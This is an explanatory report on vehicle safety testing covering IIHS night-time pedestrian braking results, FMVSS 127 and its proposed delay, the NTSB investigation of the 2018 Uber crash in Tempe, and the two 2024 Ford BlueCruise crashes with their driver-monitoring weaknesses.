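Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested that change in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars. They used three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three used cameras to detect pedestrians, and two also used radar.

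Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark while an adult mannequin moved across the road from the near or far side. The mannequin wore black clothing, a reflective jacket, black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothing. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that US guidance recommends. These options make 24 combinations with low-beam headlamps, and the testers added two with high beams and black clothing.

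The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent of its 59. The Subaru hit it in only one of 53. Across all 167 runs, the collision rate was 59 per cent.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each condition. The table shows the low-beam results for the two cars that performed poorly.

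| Car | Crossing lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, although such strips help human drivers recognise a moving person. The Mazda slowed for plain black clothing at every lighting level, so darkness alone cannot explain this. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright pieces instead of a human shape, but they did not test this. The cars would fail the requirement proposed by Hu and colleagues that a change that makes an image clearer to people must not make the software less accurate.

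The collision rates are specific to this mix of clothing and lighting and don't measure the risk to pedestrians on real roads. The testers stopped early when two successive runs gave a clear result, so each condition had only about two runs on average. Those runs are enough to show that the strips defeated two systems on this track, but three models are too few to show how common the problem is.

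Road workers' clothing also differs from the mannequin's, because its strips are usually on bright fluorescent fabric. The motoring organisation AAA tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the results at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so the problem is not limited to strips on black cloth.

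### Headlamps and night ratings

AAA also found that cars avoided the pedestrian in 60 per cent of its night tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. AASHTO Journal reports that AAA tested only four vehicles in the later study, so the figure may not represent new cars in general.

Test results depend on a car's headlamps as well as its software. In the first IIHS night ratings (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*), most cars rated "advanced" avoided a crossing pedestrian at test speeds of 12 and 25 mph with high beams, but most struggled with low beams. None of these cars avoided a pedestrian in line with their path in the 37 mph test.

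A larger analysis, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in 5,894 IIHS runs with 212 vehicles. On average, the systems responded later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than by day or with high beams.

Crash records support the track results. Pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, according to IIHS. Yet 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports.

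### Speed ceilings in the rating tests

Rating organisations also test cars against other vehicles, and for years they did so at modest speeds. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E did well in all three of the main programmes. The NTSB lists the highest speeds at which those programmes then tested AEB against a stopped car:

| Programme | Highest test speed |
|---|---|
| US government ratings | 25 mph |
| IIHS | 25 mph |
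| Euro NCAP, the European ratings | 80 km/h (49.7 mph) |

The US government also tested the collision warning, without automatic braking, at up to 45 mph.

A good score at 25 mph is weak evidence of how a system will perform at motorway speeds. A car at 74 mph needs almost nine times the braking distance of one at 25 mph, so it must recognise the stopped car from much further away. The two fatal Ford crashes described later happened at more than 70 mph, above all three speed ceilings.

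The programmes have since become harder. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to update its AEB ratings and add pedestrian tests, originally to start with model year 2026. In April 2025, IIHS published a protocol with test speeds of up to 43 mph.

Euro NCAP's 2024 protocols include "cut-out" tests, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle. These tests are closer to a common motorway danger because they give the system less time to identify the second vehicle. But the test car travels at no more than 90 km/h (56 mph), and the second vehicle is moving. A system that uses radar to pick out moving objects could pass a cut-out test and still miss a stationary car.

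### What FMVSS 127 requires

Ratings give carmakers an incentive, but FMVSS 127, the federal standard NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets a legal minimum for cars and other light vehicles. By 2022, about 90 per cent of new light vehicles had some form of AEB under a voluntary agreement. That agreement covered speeds up to 25 mph, and NHTSA found that most deaths and injuries occurred at higher speeds.

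The standard has separate requirements for avoiding a collision and for activating the brakes.

| Requirement | Speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a stopped car without help from the driver | 10–80 km/h (up to 50 mph) | Daylight |
| Avoid a stopped car when the driver also brakes | 70–100 km/h (up to 62 mph) | Daylight |
| Brake automatically for a vehicle ahead | Above 10 and below 145 km/h (90.1 mph) | Daylight or darkness |
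| Brake automatically for a pedestrian | Above 10 and below 73 km/h (45.3 mph) | Daylight or darkness |

Cars must also avoid adult and child mannequins in pedestrian tests. Testers run some of these tests in darkness, with low beams and again with high beams.

In the standard's tests, a car must avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing. The 62 mph limit often quoted in summaries applies only when the driver presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning. The regulation requires the collision-avoidance tests with a lead vehicle to be run in daylight, although the NTSB writes that the requirements for vehicles also apply at night. A car must still brake for a vehicle ahead at night, but it doesn't have to pass a test showing that it stops in time.

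Above 62 mph, the standard requires the brakes to activate but sets no minimum speed reduction. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began full braking 146 feet away. This would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But the activation requirement does not set the distance at which braking must begin. A car that began braking a tenth of a second before impact would also have activated its brakes, but would lose only about 2 mph.

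### The proposed delay to 2031

The compliance date for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, with small manufacturers following a year later. The proposal is still open for public comment, although NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the extension as already made.

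NHTSA says the technology has improved less than it expected. In its preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency was more optimistic in 2024, after tests in which many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in its rating tests. Both findings can be true, because every model must meet a standard and the earlier tests showed only what many models could do.

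Carmakers have opposed the rule from the start. Their main trade group challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The group argues that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic and would make cars brake erratically (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*).

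Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the industry had more than five years to prepare and 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The second reason is weak, since having AEB is very different from meeting the new standard. The delay is still harmful, however, because NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year once it took full effect.

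### Designing to the test

Manufacturers may tune their systems to a published test at the expense of other conditions. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins could encourage software that recognises only a narrow range of pedestrians. The Honda had earned the second-highest IIHS rating for night-time pedestrian braking in tests that used mannequins in black shirts and blue trousers, yet it did not slow for a mannequin in a reflective jacket. This is consistent with tuning to the test, though it does not show what Honda's engineers intended.

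Manufacturers can reply that speed ceilings reflect what sensors can do reliably. Ford told the NTSB that systems are more likely to select the wrong target at the longer distances needed at high speed. For example, a radar may confuse a bridge support with a stopped car.

The reply is persuasive for motorway speeds but not for the old US speed ceiling. The Mach-E did well in European tests at almost twice that speed, so the American test speeds were well below what its sensors could handle. The reply also doesn't excuse the failures with reflective clothing, since the Subaru stopped in nearly every run on the same track.

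Testers can vary the conditions to make it harder for manufacturers to tune their systems to the test. FMVSS 127 already lets testers choose any speed within a range, and Kidd and Spivey recommend adding different clothes. But more varied targets would not solve false alarms, because a manufacturer could lower its detection threshold to pass the collision tests and produce a car that brakes needlessly in traffic.

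The standard tests for unnecessary braking partly by driving the car over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. The car fails if it brakes by 0.25 g or more beyond any braking by the driver. But the test rules keep the track clear of bridges and overhead signs, which are among the objects most likely to cause false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes complaints from lorry drivers about braking triggered by guardrails and the shadows of overpasses. These complaints concern heavier vehicles and do not show how often the problem occurs.

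Testers could add a bridge to the track, but even a hundred passes without a false alarm would not rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. A car that braked for 3 per cent of motorway bridges would be dangerous. To show that the rate is much lower, manufacturers need records from ordinary driving, including the many times the car correctly did not brake.

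## The investigation of the 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was meant to do all the driving, but it was still under development, so a human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

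NTSB (2021) calls the Tempe crash the first fatal crash involving a test vehicle controlled by a developmental automated driving system. Unlike a track test, it happened in conditions that no tester had chosen. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the failure step by step, using the car's record of how its software labelled the woman it hit and where the software expected her to go.

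### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk. Radar first detected her when the car was about 107 m away. All later labels came from lidar. The label "other" meant an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
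| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
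| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software planned to steer right around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had begun to slow before the emergency only because its route turned right at the next junction.

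The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the crash falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

### From detection to a wrong prediction

The woman walked steadily across the road. The road measurements and her position at first detection imply that she covered about 9 m in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m/s. Between the times in the second and third rows of the table, she moved about 1.6 m closer to the car's lane, yet the software still predicted that she would stay where she was.

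NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains how the software made its predictions. It combined an object's tracking history (its earlier positions) with a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Three rules made this method fail:

- When an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history.
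- An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal.

Each new label therefore made the woman appear to stand still. When the software kept a label long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would. It predicted that she would cross into the car's lane only when she was almost in front of the car.

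The third rule had an exception under which the software might have predicted the crossing from her speed and direction, if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. But it never gave her that label. The NTSB attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking. Those factors better explain why the software assigned her no goal, because the NTSB also found that it could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. The bicycle may have confused the classifier, but the investigation did not test this.

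The sensors detected the pedestrian in ample time, so the system would have done well on a test that checked only the distance of first detection.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber limited the ADS's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency.

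The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could have caused needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

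When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the woman. Stopping in that distance would have required a steady deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Police found that the car could achieve about 9 m/s² on that road, so it could barely have stopped in time, and the required deceleration exceeded Uber's limit.

Removing only the delay would have helped little, because under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², more time than remained. A rough calculation that ignores the slowdown already under way gives an impact speed of about 35 mph without the delay. The same calculation gives about 23 mph with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash.

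A correct prediction would have helped far more. Even within its original limits, the car could have stopped from 45 mph in about 42 m. It was still about 50 m away when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted then that she would cross the car's path, the car could have stopped without emergency braking.

### Why 50,000 trips did not reveal the problem

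Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37.

By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without such a collision show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 17,000 trips. Even this limit overstates the evidence for the software, because an operator was supposed to step in before a mistake led to a crash. Uber was also still changing the software, so the trips did not all test the same version.

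The danger also depended on timing. Many people who cross between junctions wait for a gap in traffic, so the software's prediction makes no difference. This woman crossed in front of a car that needed to slow down to avoid hitting her. The NTSB found that methamphetamine may have impaired her perception and judgement.

Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for such encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course. Uber therefore did not need more driving to learn that people cross roads away from crosswalks, yet the software's designers had not provided for this hazard. A structured hazard analysis could have revealed the gap by examining what the software would predict for a pedestrian in each part of the road.

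Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". That is a fair description of the jaywalking and the operator's inattention. The repeated relabelling was harder to foresee from a description of the scene, but engineers could have looked for it in recorded drives.

### Volvo's disabled emergency braking

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

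After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and activated the brakes at 1.4 seconds. Without any action by the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

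These results assume ideal sensors. The simulated system recognised the woman as soon as she was within radar range and the camera's field of view, at 50 m. A car at about 45 mph covers 50 m in 2.5 seconds, so the assumed distance determined the warning time. The simulation did not test whether a real camera would have recognised a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. Uber's forward camera was different from the simulated one, but the woman became visible in its recording only about two seconds before impact.

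The system's stated limits are another reason for caution. Its pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, but the car was travelling slightly faster when the simulated brakes activated. The function could also slow the car by at most 28 mph, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph. Volvo chose the variations to cover uncertainty about one event, so the figure of 17 out of 20 is not a probability.

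Physical tests provide better evidence. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 Volvo XC90 at the crash speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In Euro NCAP tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path while the car was travelling at up to 37 mph, somewhat below the speed in Tempe.

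The simulation and tests indicate that Volvo's system would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. NTSB concluded that disabling the system without replacing all its capabilities had removed a layer of safety. The problems that led Uber to disable it were real but solvable. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

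### The operator and the company

Because Volvo's AEB was off and Uber's own braking was restricted, Uber relied on the operator to act in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, during the previous loop, on the same stretch of road as the crash. She looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

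According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 m from the crash site. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m away. The test shows that the woman was visible, but because the officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see someone, it doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

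The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Investigators described her behaviour as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Complacency makes road testing harder as the software improves, because operators see fewer failures and become less ready for the next one. Production cars that need driver supervision have a similar problem, which the next section covers.

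Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in the crash. In autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second person in each car. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars.

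At the time of the crash, the group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety alongside other duties and had no experience in safety management.

### The probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cwas the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

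The probable cause statement does not mention the discarded tracking history or the suppressed braking. Investigators expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so they concentrated on the safeguards that should have prevented those mistakes from causing harm. That is a sensible approach to road testing, but a designer who read only the probable cause would miss the most useful technical findings. The statement also puts the most emphasis on the operator's failure to monitor the automated system, a task that people do very poorly by the investigators' own account.

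Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had changed both the software and the supervision:

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| A new label erased an object's tracking history | The software kept the history |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal | They could have the goal of crossing |
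| The ADS suppressed emergency braking for one second | It braked without this delay |
| It did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable | It braked hard to reduce the impact |
| Volvo's AEB was off during automated driving | Volvo's AEB stayed on |
| One operator, with occasional video checks | Two operators, with immediate alerts when the driver looked away |

Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. This is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph, because a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance and can wait longer before deciding to brake.

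Uber also ran data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before it. This shows that Uber had fixed the failure in this scene, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes, because the engineers already knew this one when they made the changes.

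### What became of the recommendations

NTSB cannot make rules, so it issued six recommendations to organisations that could act.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | Still open in June 2026 |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments and check for adequate safeguards | Still open in June 2026 |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | No closure listed |
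| Arizona | Have experts review each application before granting a permit | No closure listed |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Encourage other states to adopt the same two measures | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish introducing a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The closure dates come from NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which also reports that another developer has since acquired Uber's group. NHTSA, the federal regulator, still lists the two recommendations made to it as open.

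In its reply, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments mandatory. It argued that developers disagreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. NTSB classified this response as unacceptable. When NTSB completed its Tempe investigation, only 16 companies had submitted a voluntary assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

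NHTSA had a point about perception, since NTSB also acknowledged that a standard measure would be hard to develop. But a regulator does not need such a measure to check whether a company monitors its operators or has disabled a car's emergency braking, and these checks would have addressed two of the main weaknesses in Tempe. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) later proposed a federal evaluation programme, but participation would be voluntary.

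### Test cases a designer could write

The investigation is detailed enough for a designer to turn each weakness into a test.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| At night, a person pushing a bicycle crosses away from a crosswalk in front of a car at 45 mph | The software predicts the crossing early enough for the car to stop within its normal braking limits |
| Engineers replay the same scene and change the object's label several times a second | The predicted path continues to follow the object's measured movement |
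| An object of unknown type moves sideways towards the car's lane | The software predicts that it will keep moving |
| A person steps out too late for the car to stop | The car brakes as hard as it safely can |
| A person walks towards the road but stops at the kerb | The car does not brake hard |
| The operator looks down for several seconds | The car gives an immediate alert |

The first test should become a logical scenario with ranges for walking speed, crossing angle, lighting and car speed. Testers could also replace the bicycle with a pram, wheelchair or shopping trolley. Otherwise, developers might train the software to recognise a person with a bicycle but not one with a trolley.

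The second test needs no track or new recordings. It is also the most specific to this crash, because it checks whether the software can predict that an object is about to enter the car's lane even when it has given the object the wrong label. The fifth test guards against a simple but dangerous fix, in which the car brakes for everyone near the road. It needs many more runs than the others to rule out frequent false alarms.

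One crash cannot show how often labels changed in ordinary traffic, or whether other companies' software had the same rules. It also cannot show which of Uber's changes mattered most, because the September 2018 software included all the prediction and braking changes, along with others. Engineers could separate their effects by replaying the crash data with one change at a time.

Uber could have estimated how common the problem was from its existing recordings. For every tracked object, engineers could have compared the position the software predicted with the object's actual position one or two seconds later. People crossing the road would have produced large errors even when they were in no danger, so the company could have found the problem without waiting for a collision.

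## Foreseeable misuse and the two Ford BlueCruise crashes

Uber's operator in Tempe was a paid test driver who was not allowed to use her phone, and she still stopped watching the road. People who buy a car with partial automation have no supervisor and much less training, so a carmaker can expect some of them to look away too.

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles on American motorways at night, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways but requires them to watch the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In both crashes, a known limit of perception coincided with a predictable lapse by the driver.

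### Misuse in ISO 21448 and EU law

ISO 21448 distinguishes between direct and indirect misuse. Reading the navigation screen while the car steers is indirect misuse, because the sensors work as well as before but the driver isn't ready to correct their mistakes. Setting the cruise control far above the speed limit is closer to direct misuse if the system responds to fewer hazards at high speed, as Ford's does.

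The standard's exclusion of deliberate tampering is hard to apply to a phone held in front of the windscreen. A driver may hold it there to avoid an alert or for comfort. The monitoring camera records the same posture in both cases, so a developer should analyse the posture whatever the driver's intention.

European Union law uses the same idea. The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of both such misuse and intended use. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, similarly defines such misuse as use that departs from the instructions as a result of readily predictable behaviour. Under this definition, manufacturers must still consider what happens when people ignore a warning in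 the manual.

Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules that now address inattention more concretely. According to the NTSB, the EU has required systems that monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

### The driver as the backup for perception

A Level 2 system can miss a hazard without causing a crash, because the driver is supposed to notice it. Safety therefore depends on how often the system and the driver both miss the same hazard.

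Suppose that a car's emergency braking misses one in ten stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speed. An attentive driver fails to respond to one in 1,000 of them and a distracted driver to half. If drivers are distracted for a share *q* of the time, the probability that nobody responds to a given stationary vehicle is

0.1 × [(1 − *q*) × 0.001 + *q* × 0.5].

| Share of time distracted (invented figures) | Stationary vehicles that neither car nor driver responds to |
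|---|---|
| 2% | About 1 in 910 |
| 10% | About 1 in 200 |

If automation raises distraction from 2 to 10 per cent, collisions become more than four times as frequent, even with the same sensors. To offset this, engineers would have to reduce the system's miss rate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

The formula also holds only if the two failures are independent, and they probably are not on a quiet road at night. Darkness makes a stopped car harder for a camera to detect, and sparse traffic gives the driver little reason to expect one. These conditions weaken both protections at once, as the spray did in the earlier fault tree.

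Crash data are consistent with this concern. The NTSB cites an IIHS study that did not find a lower crash rate for Nissan and BMW models with partial automation than for similar models with only crash-avoidance systems. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear view

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70 mph. The road was dry, straight and lit. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, probably with at least some of its rear lights on. The Honda's driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

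The Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver further ahead had noticed it in time to change lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station and later told police he had seen only "a black thing".

BlueCruise had two ways to slow for the Honda, and both had known limits. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control was designed not to respond to a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. (Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, gives 62 mph, but both Fords were going faster than either figure.) Ford did this to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it needed high confidence from the combined radar and camera data.

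Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary target confidently enough to brake in such conditions. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a known performance insufficiency. The owner's manual warned that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, but it did not explain that above 65 mph the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles. Even a driver who had studied the manual would not have known when avoiding a stopped car depended entirely on him.

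What the Ford's sensors detected is unknown because the module that should have stored their output and the camera images recorded nothing. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power as the cause, although the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash.

### Philadelphia: a detection 0.4 seconds before impact

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both of the other drivers, one standing beside the Elantra and the other getting out of it.

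This time the module stored two seconds of data from before the crash. Shortly before the impact, a Hyundai Genesis had swerved around the stopped cars.

| Seconds before impact | Output of radar–camera fusion | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, about 5 m to the right | The Genesis leaving the lane |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle | The Elantra was ahead but undetected |
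| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | The Elantra |
| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead | The Elantra |

The system rated its confidence in the stationary vehicle at 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The camera's threat detection never registered anything, so the late detection probably came from radar. In the last 0.2 seconds the system requested a collision warning, but the module did not record whether the driver received it.

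An image stored one second before impact shows a car about 100 feet (30 m) ahead and what appears to be a person beside it. The scene was therefore at least partly visible to the camera, but the stored image is too coarse to show how hard the car was to recognise. The Ford was travelling too fast for the person to have triggered braking, because its pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph.

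Lowering the confidence threshold would have helped very little. If the car had started braking 0.4 seconds before impact and reached full braking of 1 g after 0.2 seconds, it would have slowed by only about 4 to 7 mph. Under the same assumptions, stopping from 72 mph takes about 59 m, so the car would have had to start braking 1.8 seconds before impact, when the Genesis was still moving out of the way.

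Partial braking was more realistic. The NTSB calculated that a car at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet before a stopped vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. The Philadelphia car passed that point about 1.4 seconds before impact, when the fusion system was reporting an empty lane. Developers therefore need to find out why the system took another second to detect the Elantra. Investigators had only two seconds of data, so they could not even establish when the Genesis had changed lanes.

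The 23-year-old driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. An image from the car's interior camera shows her facing forward with a dark, phone-like object in her hand, and the monitoring system classified her as attentive.

### Brief glances that reset the timer

BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the system gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back at the road, it adds stronger alerts and eventually slows the car.

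Any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds normally resets the five-second timer. A driver could therefore keep looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds without ever getting an alert. This driver would watch the road only 4 per cent of the time.

The driver in San Antonio came close to this pattern. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between and after these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

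A driver can easily miss a stopped car in such short glances. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people who saw brief clips of driving scenes missed 57 per cent of sudden hazards when only 1 per cent of the clips contained one. In a driving simulator, people took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After looking inside for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

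Besides the resetting timer, the system had another weakness. A single glance up could end an alert without restoring the driver's attention. The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, both for longer glances away. At the second alert, the Honda was already in view about 270 m ahead. He must have looked up to end the alert, but he was soon looking at the screen again.

### The phone test with an exemplar driver

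For the Philadelphia crash, investigators tested whether the camera could register a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. In November 2024 they placed a driver of similar height in another 2022 Mach-E at a Ford site. They adjusted the seat, the wheel and the driver's arms to match the picture from the crash. The car stayed still while Ford simulated the monitoring system's operation.

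The driver looked at markers on and below the windscreen, first without a phone and then while holding one at the top of the steering wheel. Each time, the investigators recorded where the system estimated he was looking.

| Where the driver looked | Where the system placed his gaze |
|---|---|
| Windscreen | Windscreen, in all six trials |
| Just below the windscreen | Instruments in five trials, alternating with windscreen in one |
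| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright or sideways | Windscreen, in both trials |

The system generally measured gaze direction correctly, but the phone was in the same direction as the road. The camera, mounted on the steering column, could not detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so a more accurate eye tracker in the same place would have had the same blind spot.

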